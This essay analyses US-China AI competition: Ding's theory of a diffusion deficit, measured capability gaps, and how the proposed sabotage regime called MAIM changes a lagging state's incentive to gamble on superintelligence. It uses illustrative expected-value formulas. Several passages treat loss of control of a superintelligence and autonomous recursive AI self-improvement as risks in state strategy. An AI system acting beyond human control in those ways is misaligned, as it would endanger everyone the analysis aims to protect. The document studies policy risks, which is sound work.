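### Inventing well and adopting badly

A country can have excellent AI laboratories and still use AI poorly. Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that this happens often enough to mislead people who study the rise of great powers. They tend to count new inventions, although a country's growth depends more on how widely its firms adopt them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) calls the ability to invent "innovation capacity" and the ability to spread inventions "diffusion capacity".

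Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. They raise productivity only after many firms have reorganised their work around them, which can take decades. This reorganisation depends more on many ordinary engineers, and on links between universities and firms that spread know-how, than on a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its factories and became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, while American firms put computers to wider use.

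Ding thinks China is worse at adopting technology than at inventing it. If he is right, China could be close behind the United States in developing frontier AI while falling further behind in adopting it. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he also discusses how decentralised systems helped the United States win the Cold War.

Most of the evidence for a Chinese deficit predates the spread of generative AI. Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, a podcast interview with Ding, raises the possibility that China's large technology companies and its enthusiasm for open-source software are closing the gap. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses the book in which Ding sets out his theory of great-power transitions, which Daniel Drezner calls "apolitical". That limits the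 theory's usefulness here, because a government may react to a gap long before the gap changes its growth rate.

In testimony to the US Senate, Ding (2023) said that his argument concerned long-term economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A bid for superintelligence is one of those other ways. If superintelligence were a general-purpose technology like electricity, a country that adopted AI badly would adopt superintelligence badly too, even if it built it first. A bid makes sense for such a country only if it expects superintelligence to do much of the work of adoption itself, or to produce weapons so powerful that slow adoption by its firms no longer matters.

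### How far behind the frontier is China?

Chinese AI companies are several months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

More recent measurements mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are now largely Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the comparison gives a rough idea of the gap between the two countries. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. It found that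 on short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like American models released four months earlier, while in simulated attacks on whole computer networks it was nearly seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that its results concern only cyber capabilities.

CAISI found a larger gap for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, which was about eight months behind the leading American models in tests that also covered science and mathematics. By October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

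The gap sounds much smaller when it is reported as a percentage. An October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Caixin Global (2026) reports a figure of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index.

These percentages are small partly because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. On one set of school mathematics problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On a harder software test, in which models had to rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. CAISI does not publish that test, so developers cannot train their models on it. A state planning a superintelligence bid should care more about the harder test.

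Allowing for differences between tests, the gap was probably between four and eight months in the middle of 2026. It may have widened since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026, reports a projection that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through datacentres elsewhere in Asia, and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

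With a lag this small, China would have a plausible chance of succeeding in a bid, though a smaller chance than the United States. Its main shortage is computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that, as of March 2025, about 75 per cent of the computing power in a sample of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The sample covered only a fraction of the world's total. China has no comparable shortage of electricity, since it generates more than twice as much as the United States.

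### Who is behind in using AI?

Diffusion is harder to measure than capability, and the United States does not clearly lead in it. In a 2024 survey of business decision-makers for the software company SAS, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of Americans. But 24 per cent of the American organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19 per cent of the Chinese ones. Two years later those percentages are certainly out of date, but they show that which country leads can depend on what counts as adoption. Rebuilding a company's accounts or supply chain around AI can take years, much longer than trying a chatbot.

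China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But China also has far more factory workers, and many industrial robots repeat fixed movements with little or no modern AI. Caixin Global, citing the AI Index, reports that robots succeeded in only about 12 per cent of real-world tasks. The installation figures are therefore better evidence of China's ability to make and install machines than of how well it uses AI. That ability would matter a great deal if AI made robots more capable.

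Chinese companies, above all DJI, make most of the world's small commercial drones. The American armed forces have more recent experience of combat and complex operations, but the United States would struggle to match Chinese production in a long war. Outsiders know little about how well either military has worked AI into its daily routines.

The Chinese government has made diffusion an explicit goal. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Officials did not make clear what would count, and a phone with a built-in assistant might be enough. Official statistics show rapid growth in personal use, from 249 million users of generative AI at the end of 2024 to 602 million a year later. This growth is encouraging for Beijing, but it is weak evidence that factories and hospitals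 have become more productive.

The next table shows which country each measure would make the laggard.

| Measure | Comparison | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Best models | United States ahead by roughly four to eight months, mid-2026 | China, at the frontier |
| AI computing power | United States ahead by about five to one in a 2025 sample | China, at the frontier |
| Generative AI in organisations | China ahead in any use, United States in full implementation, 2024 | Unclear, in diffusion |
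| Factory robots | China installed nearly nine times as many in 2024 | United States, in diffusion |
| Small commercial drones | Chinese companies make most of them | United States, in diffusion |

Either country could therefore be the losing state that gambles on superintelligence. If factories and drones decide the competition, the United States is losing in diffusion, though it leads at the frontier and has the best laboratories for attempting a bid. If the competition depends on the engineering skills and business software that Ding emphasises, China is probably losing in diffusion, though it remains within a few months of the frontier. The United States currently has much greater means to make a bid, although people debating the question usually treat China as the state that might gamble.

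### Could a laggard leap ahead?

A state that is behind in frontier AI needs more than steady progress to win, because its rival is also advancing. It might hope for better algorithms, pool its chips, steal or copy its rival's models, or have AI systems do AI research.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. In July 2025 the American company xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 100 times as much computation to train as a model that Alibaba released two weeks later. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the capability index and Alibaba's model 145.3, a difference within the margin of error. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of chips need not keep a good laboratory far from the frontier.

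Catching up this way is easier than overtaking. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a state with a fifth of its rival's computing power would need about 19 months to be able to train what its rival can train today. The rival would meanwhile use the same improvements to train better models. It could also test more ideas, because it has more chips for experiments. Published research therefore helps the state that is behind to catch up, but research that companies keep secret tends to help the leader.

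Over a longer period, algorithms may matter more than chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that algorithmic improvements will eventually let states or other groups build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Epoch AI has found that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less. If this trend continued, a laggard would be very unlikely to lose the means to make a bid, but its chance of being first might not improve because many others would have the means too.

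Pooling chips is a more immediate option. The United States has a 75 per cent share of the 2025 sample and China has 15 per cent. If American companies used 40 per cent of their share for research, divided equally among five laboratories, each laboratory would have 6 per cent of the total. If China put 80 per cent of its chips into one project, that project would have 12 per cent, twice as much as any of the American laboratories. China has plenty of room to consolidate, since its market has more than 1,100 language models, according to Mint.

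This advantage would last only until the United States did the same, which would give it a project with 60. Pooling therefore favours a laggard that can act secretly or whose rival is slow to respond. Pooling is also harder than adding up the chips, because they sit in different datacentres and come from different makers. DeepSeek, for example, is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. And a government that took chips away from everyday services would fall further behind in diffusion, which would leave it worse off if the bid failed. In the earlier example, where the state had a 10 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent risk of losing control, it should bid if second place is worth less than 0.217 when the penalty for failure is 0.05. If the penalty rises to 0.08, that threshold falls to 0.147.

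Copying can save the lagging side years of work. One method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

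Distillation helps a state that is behind to catch up, but it is a poor way to get ahead because the new model learns from one that already exists. It may also fail to pass on important abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did badly in tests of offensive hacking. This would make sense if the American models it learned from refused to demonstrate hacking. But the result is uncertain, since CAISI based its estimate of the model's cyber capability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

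Stealing a model's weights would be more powerful, because the thief would have the model itself and could remove its safeguards. The Soviet atomic project is a fair precedent. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs saved the project perhaps a year or two, and it tested its first bomb four years after the Americans did. A thief would also need chips to run and improve the model. Even so, theft could put a laggard ahead if the leader had paused to test a dangerous model and the laggard used the stolen copy immediately.

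Automated research could make a small lead decisive. Rendall and colleagues see the large role that AI coding agents already play in AI engineering as an early sign of a self-reinforcing cycle. The state with the best models has the best automated researchers and more chips to run them on, so this route favours the leader. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lag would amount to five years of progress at the old speed. A laggard might compensate by giving its systems more autonomy than the leader would dare to, but that would raise the risk of losing control. Its best chance would come if it pressed ahead while the leader held back.

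### Does either government intend to make a bid?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, partly because AI development lacks the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies give away the weights of some of their best models, which would be a strange policy for a government that saw them as steps towards a decisive weapon. AI Plus is also mainly a plan for using AI. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the US lobbying that depicts a race comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from policies meant to win it. Industries with privileged information have exaggerated foreign threats before.

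The contrary evidence is weaker but not negligible. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. The month before, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had called artificial superintelligence his company's ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said that he wants to build AGI. These are the ambitions of companies, not the state, but if the government changed its mind, laboratories would already be working in that direction.

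Rendall and colleagues qualify their claim that China is not obviously racing with the words "at any rate in public". The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that public restraint can conceal a large project. A secret frontier AI project would be harder to hide in some respects, because it would need huge datacentres and many of the country's best-known researchers. If those researchers stopped publishing and their companies stopped releasing weights, that would be a reason to reconsider whether China is racing, though commercial motives could produce the same changes.

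The American evidence points in both directions too. The Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance". Yet, as Rendall and colleagues note, it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to explain if it believed it was in a race for control of the world. American companies openly pursue superintelligence with private money. Washington could therefore benefit from a successful project without deciding to start one, or take over one that was close to success. This makes American intentions especially hard for Beijing to read.

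### Feeling behind and being behind

A government acts on the decline it perceives, which can differ considerably from the decline analysts measure. On 8 July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a six-month-old American model. Nine days later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the newly released Kimi K3, which had beaten the best American models in a test of building websites, as having reset the race overnight. American officials had previously taken comfort from estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

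The alarm did not last. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July, but The Korea Times reported in September that newer American models had pushed it down to ninth. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware described a "floundering frontier" in China. Some of this movement was real, but much of it came from the timing of releases and the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis, whose index had ranked Kimi K3, had also recently changed its scoring method, which pushed Chinese models slightly further down.

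Developers' claims add to the confusion. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 ranked roughly between two recent American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, in coding ability. But CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software test. CAISI is an American agency and might prefer to find an American lead, but AISI's independent tests gave similar results for the model's cyber abilities.

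Officials also notice progress at the frontier more easily than diffusion. A new model comes with a release date, a score and a ranking, but no similar event shows that a country's hospitals have fallen behind in using AI. American leaders might panic over a Chinese model even though their country still led at the frontier. They might also take comfort in that lead and miss a growing disadvantage in robots and drones. Chinese leaders could overlook slow adoption in ordinary firms if the news was about a narrowing gap at the frontier.

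A reversal could be more dangerous than a steady lag. If the Chinese government expected to catch up and then saw the gap widen because of foreign restrictions, it would resemble the stalled powers that worry Brands and Beckley. It would be used to gaining ground, so a position it would have welcomed a few years earlier could now feel like a loss, even if the measured gap were no larger than in 2024. If it blamed the restrictions, it would also have reason to expect worse, because the United States could tighten them again.

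## How do threats of sabotage change the gamble?

A country that uses AI badly but has laboratories near the frontier may be tempted to bid for superintelligence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed sabotage regime, it should expect its rivals to try to stop it. Most of the debate over MAIM is about a Chinese government that wants to halt an American project that is ahead. If a country that is behind makes the bid, the leader is instead threatening a state that may feel it has little to lose.

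The calculations below are illustrative, like the earlier ones. They treat sabotage only as a chance that a bid fails and a loss to the state that made the bid.

### How strong does the threat have to be?

Let d be the probability that rivals stop a bid before it succeeds or goes wrong. The state then falls back to F, the value of a harmless failure, minus any punishment P that its rivals add, such as sanctions. It should bid if

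(1 − d)[s + (1 − s − x)F] + d(F − P) > A

As before, let the chance of success s be 0.10, the risk of losing control x be 0.20, and F be 0.05 below A, the value of second place. Without sabotage, the state should bid if A is below about 0.217. At A = 0.20 the bid is worth 0.205, barely more than second place, so a d above 9 per cent deters the state even if P is zero. At A = 0.10 the bid is worth 0.135, and with P still at zero, d has to be above 41 per cent to deter it. At A = 0.05 the bid is worth 0.10, twice as much as second place, and d has to be above 50 per cent.

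Punishment lowers these figures only for a state that still has something to lose. In the table, the largest possible punishment leaves the state with 0, which is as bad as losing control of a superintelligence.

| Value of second place (A) | d needed without punishment | Largest punishment | d needed with that punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9% | 0.15 | 2% |
| 0.15 | 29% | 0.10 | 12% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 0.05 | 26% |
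| 0.05 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage alone can deter a highly motivated state, and expects it to delay a project rather than end it. MAIM would then require threats against targets outside the project, which makes uncontrolled escalation more likely. The last column suggests that even these threats would do little to deter the states with the strongest reason to gamble. Governments that are fairly content can lose a lot from punishment, but they need little deterrence.

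Punishment can deter even less when a ruler's own fate is at stake. Sanctions fall on the country, and a ruler who expects prison after accepting second place may care little about them. A ruler who cares only about staying in office, and would lose it either by accepting second place or by bidding and failing, should bid unless d is 100 per cent.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it, so it may as well go ahead. The formula partly supports them. If a state whose bid was stopped ended up no worse off than if it had never tried, the threat would not deter a state that wanted to bid unless sabotage was certain to stop it, because the state would sometimes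 get its gamble and otherwise still come second. In the column without punishment, the whole deterrent effect comes from the 0.05 that a state loses if its bid fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a state determined to race whatever happens. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals could be surer of its intentions. The first effect could be large. If protecting the project cut the chance of success from 10 to 7 per cent, the d needed without punishment would fall from 41 to 12 per cent at A = 0.10, and from 50 to 29 per cent at A = 0.05. Protection would probably set a laggard back more than a leader, because a laggard has few chips and engineers to spare.

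Even if the threat of sabotage fails to deter a state, the sabotage itself can still prevent a disaster. Suppose a state at A = 0.05 goes ahead even though its rivals have a 40 per cent chance of stopping it. The risk that it loses control then falls from 20 to 12 per cent.

### If the leader has to hold back too

MAIM should restrain the leader as well, and this may matter more to a laggard than the threat against its own project. Part of what makes second place bad is the chance that the leader will build superintelligence first. Let r be the chance that the leader completes a bid, and suppose second place is worth 0.40 if it does not and 0.05 if it does. Then

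A = 0.40(1 − r) + 0.05r

If r is 0.6, A is 0.19, which is below the flip point of 0.217, so the laggard should gamble. If the threat of sabotage cuts r to 0.2, A rises to 0.33 and the laggard no longer has a motive to gamble. Cutting r to anything below about 0.52 would also remove the motive.

Unlike the threat, this assurance works even if the laggard could hide a bid perfectly. It also weakens the logic of Tan's "suicide region", where states deploy a dangerous system because holding back doesn't protect them from a rival's disaster. A state that could count on stopping its rival would have some protection.

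However, assurance does not prevent slow decline. Suppose that losing ground in factories, markets and armed forces makes second place worth only 0.20 even if the leader never builds superintelligence. Cutting r from 0.6 to 0.2 then raises A only from 0.11 to 0.17, and the laggard should still bid. It should bid even if the leader were guaranteed never to succeed. Assurance would still make the laggard easier to deter, since the d needed to deter it without punishment would fall from 39 to 22 per cent.

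The laggard also has to believe the assurance. If the leader secretly holds back, or announces restraint that nobody believes, the laggard's estimate of r stays high. This is one reason a laggard might value its own ability to sabotage the leader more than any promise.

### Can a safety net encourage a bid?

Sabotage can also make a bid more attractive. Suppose the leader sabotages a laggard's project only if the project runs out of control, and always manages to stop it. Loss of control then becomes a harmless failure. For a state at A = 0.30, this raises the value of a bid from 0.275 to 0.325, so the gamble becomes worth taking. The flip point rises from 0.217 to 0.55.

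The leader would not have to catch every runaway project for the state to gamble. At A = 0.30, the state should bid once it believes that its rivals would catch more than half of them. If they would catch 60 per cent, a state that would not otherwise have bid makes a bid with an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe. Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races produces a similar result when dangerous technology becomes safer.

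A leader could remove this insurance by punishing the state whose project it had to stop. At A = 0.30, the punishment would need to lower that state's payoff by more than 0.125, half of what a failed bid leaves it. The leader could also step in earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to respond to an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with full autonomy, rather than wait until the systems stop obeying. A laggard that expected this could not count on its rivals to hold off until it lost control.

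However, a leader may hesitate to risk war by intervening early, when a project is still ambiguous, but act without hesitation in an obvious emergency. It would then be insuring the laggard against disaster, even if it didn't intend to.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Rivals can stop only a project they know about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could follow each other's progress well enough. He thinks MAIM relies too much on watching chips, computing power and datacentres, when progress may come from better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold adds that a breakthrough may come too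 quickly for rivals to respond, and that research spread over many laboratories is hard to follow. Spying to check on a rival is also hard to distinguish from spying to overtake it, so even checking can cause alarm.

A leader that missed a project might lose to the laggard, and one that misread harmless activity might attack a state that was doing nothing wrong. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. This example should worry a state that is losing in AI diffusion, because building such a service is a sensible way to catch up.

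False alarms weaken deterrence because they make restraint less safe. Suppose a state at A = 0.10 has a 20 per cent chance of being sabotaged even if it makes no bid, and the sabotage would harm it as much as a failed bid. To deter the state without punishment, d would then have to be above 53 per cent, up from 41 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that these dangers come from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the dangers, but it does not raise d.

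They also disagree about how much time rivals would have. Abecassis thinks a recursion might be over too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years for it to produce superintelligence. He also objects that AI companies are automating research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses a line, a problem that critics of deterrence call salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

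MIRI also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a process that starts with espionage and rough warnings and becomes more exact as states agree on ways to verify each other's conduct. That might work between two states that both want stability, but it is less promising with a laggard that has already decided to cheat.

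A desperate laggard's progress is in some ways harder for rivals to see than another state's. Arnold observes that a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to spread false information understating its progress. Rivals might readily believe this of a laggard because they already think it is behind. A shortage of chips also pushes a laggard towards better algorithms, which are harder to see from outside. But a laggard may have to pool most of its best chips in one project, which its rivals might well notice.

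A laggard could also hurry. Suppose its rivals have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding and stopping a bid. They would stop a two-year project 71 per cent of the time and a six-month project 26 per cent of the time. Suppose too that rushing leaves the chance of success at 10 per cent if nobody stops the project, but raises the risk of losing control from 20 to 30 per cent. A state at A = 0.10 should then reject the slow project, which is worth 0.075, and choose the rushed one, which is worth 0.109.

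With no threat of sabotage, the same desperate state would have preferred the slow project, worth 0.135, to the rushed one, worth 0.130. The threat makes it choose the rushed project, which raises the overall risk of catastrophe from 20 to about 22 per cent, even though rivals stop a quarter of the rushed projects. In this example, the threat also deters a moderately unhappy lagging state, at A = 0.20, from pursuing either project.

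### Would sabotage work, and would anyone dare?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence reliable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and retaliation is almost sure to do terrible damage, but an attack on an AI project may fail, and the victim may be able to rebuild. They also think states might not carry out the threat. A 2018 review of American nuclear policy said the United States might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese sabotage attempt could risk nuclear war. China's leaders might prefer to risk American superintelligence.

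Abecassis is similarly doubtful. In the exercises he has seen, where participants play governments in an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's projects. This slows both projects but does not stop them. He admits that the sample is limited, and players in an exercise do not have to face the consequences of a real war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear weapons, since MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They argue that the prospect of losing its project deters a state even if it could not tell who had sabotaged it. They consider today's frontier projects highly vulnerable and say that protecting them would take time and make them less competitive. They also expect attitudes to change, as many people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd.

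Hendrycks and Khoja cite American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for pre-emption. This is encouraging evidence that a strong state would be willing to act, but unlike the laggards with the best chance of building superintelligence, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

How much a delay matters depends on what the leader is doing. If the leader is racing too, losing six months may end a laggard's hopes, because it started behind and has limited time to succeed. If the leader is keeping to an agreement not to build superintelligence, the leader won't build it first, so a delayed laggard loses money and declines somewhat further but can try again. Abecassis's worry that delay is too weak a threat is therefore strongest when a laggard breaks an agreement that the leader is honouring.

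A similar calculation applies to the leader's decision whether to sabotage the project. Suppose the leader values its current position at 0.90, the laggard building superintelligence at 0.10, and a loss of control or a nuclear war at 0. With s at 0.10 and x at 0.20, the laggard's bid lowers the leader's expected value by 0.26. If sabotage was certain to work, the leader should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 29 per cent to stop the bid. If the leader was only 50 per cent sure that the project was a bid for superintelligence, the limit would be 14 per cent, and if it was 20 per cent sure, about 6 per cent.

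Most of the 0.26 comes from the risk that the laggard will lose control, rather than the risk that it will win. The leader's threat is therefore easier to believe when the laggard is reckless, provided the leader knows about the recklessness. But desperation also makes the laggard's threat to retaliate more convincing, because the laggard expects little from peace while the leader has a comfortable position to protect.

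MIRI mentions in MAIM's favour that many governments dislike risk, so a high chance of losing an expensive project might deter them even if the expected value favoured a bid. But a government that sees second place as a loss may seek risk instead. Abecassis himself warns that fear, ambition or a sense of crisis could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney, a critic of the argument, estimates the chance that it holds with the United States as the developer and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of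 risking a world war. The chance that all three conditions hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

These are one researcher's judgements about a leader's project, and a six-month delay would not necessarily defeat a bid. Still, they suggest how weak the threat might look to a sceptical government. If a laggard set d at 25 per cent and feared no further punishment, it would accept second place at A = 0.20 but gamble at A = 0.15. Delaney also thinks MAIM could last only if states could verify each other's conduct. Otherwise each would feel pressure to attempt a secret breakout before its rival.

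### Could the threat itself start a war?

The critics at RAND also fear that MAIM would be dangerous even if states took it seriously. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the warning from his commentary with Rehman and Mueller that it could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each state would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, ready to start a war over a threshold that nobody could define. Mazarr thinks neither state could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack, which rewards speed.

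Arnold describes how threats of sabotage could escalate. A state that thinks its rival is about to attack its AI projects may attack first, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even sooner.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if one state is about to gain a decisive advantage, others will be tempted to attack it with or without MAIM. The doctrine is supposed to make their response more orderly. States would discuss what they could not tolerate, warn before acting and start with limited measures, so that a rival had time to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to fortify their AI projects in ways that others would see as preparation for a bid for such an advantage.

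Much of this disagreement is about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps over a long period, with progress in some fields well ahead of others, so no single moment would offer complete dominance. He reports that most accounts of official thinking in China describe a gradual competition in which applying AI and spreading its use matter as much as the capability of the best models. If he is right, threats of sabotage would make a fairly stable situation dangerous, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, the danger already exists and the question is how to manage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say they cannot determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

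Orderly escalation works best with a government that has time to reconsider. A laggard that thinks its chance will soon disappear may treat the first act of sabotage as a reason to finish quickly. Expecting this, the leader may want to skip mild warnings and begin with something harsher. Any misunderstanding would then be more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM already requires all important decision-makers to understand it, and they recall the worry from nuclear crises that there is always someone who has not received the message.

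Mazarr would replace MAIM with formal commitments by the United States and China not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, together with better intelligence, continued investment and measures to make their societies more resilient. This would lower the risk of war through false alarm, but it would also remove the threat of sabotage against a laggard's bid. A laggard at A = 0.20 that had held back for fear of sabotage would then be just willing to gamble, unless the greater sense of security raised A above 0.217. Mazarr's approach might well achieve that small increase, but a state at A = 0.05 would have to become much more comfortable with second place.

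### Sabotaging the leader instead

A laggard that fears the leader's superintelligence could instead try to stop the leader's project. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects because Russia has no other way to compete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a laggard could also steal its rival's models. Both options make it harder for the leader to turn an early success into lasting dominance, so the laggard has less reason to gamble on building superintelligence itself.

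A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM and counts theft as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft can also give the trailing state what it needs to make its own bid for superintelligence. Delaney argues that a state that attacked its rival's AI projects while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke escalation, whereas one that truly feared superintelligence might agree to limit its own development in return.

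For the laggard discussed earlier, second place is worth 0.40 if the leader never completes a bid and 0.05 if it does. When r, the probability that the leader completes a bid, is 0.6, accepting second place is worth 0.19 and bidding is worth 0.198. If sabotage would halve r but carry a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, an outcome worth 0, sabotage would be worth about 0.27, and the laggard should prefer it to a bid.

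This option may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments and companies to protect frontier projects better as the stakes rise, perhaps with AI systems that find and fix security flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattack stopped working, deterrence would depend on threats to fire missiles at datacentres, which they call dangerously unstable. They add that some states could reach this point before others. Those with weaker means of covert attack would be the first left with few options. In the example, if missile strikes were equally effective but carried a 50 per cent risk of nuclear war, attacking would be worth only about 0.15, and the laggard's best choice would again be its own bid.

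Rendall and colleagues doubt that nuclear powers would launch a preventive attack, and cite a 2025 RAND working paper on the subject, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Delaney thinks such attacks would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Without such a war, a laggard that could no longer sabotage the leader covertly might well find a secret research project less frightening than a missile strike.

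Protecting AI projects from attack can therefore encourage a laggard to gamble. Mazarr wants countries to disperse and defend their AI systems so that nobody would gain by striking first, and Frelinger and Mueller propose to discourage conflict by making the wider AI ecosystem more resilient. This should make a leader less nervous about a surprise attack. But a laggard that can no longer disrupt the leader's most advanced projects has to rely on the leader's restraint. If it doubts that restraint, r rises, second place looks worse, and its own bid becomes more tempting. Leaders could reduce this danger by protecting hospitals, power grids and everyday AI services more heavily than the projects their rivals fear.

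## What would make second place acceptable?

A leader can try to raise A, the value of second place to the laggard, instead of threatening a bid for superintelligence. In the earlier example, with a 10 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent risk of losing control, the laggard gambles if A is below 0.217. Most offers suffer from the commitment problem because the leader can withdraw them once it is further ahead.

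### How much would the loser lose?

James Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem helps to explain preventive wars, thinks a nuclear power has much less to fear from losing than most people in this debate assume. He intends his argument, a chapter in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), to cover superintelligence as well as lesser systems. His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. The United States has thousands more warheads but still cannot make North Korea give up its own.

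Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the result, as a government fighting for its survival probably does. This should reassure a state that is losing in AI diffusion. A rival might use AI to become very rich and build the best arms industry in the world, but Fearon argues that it still could not conquer a country able to destroy some of its cities.

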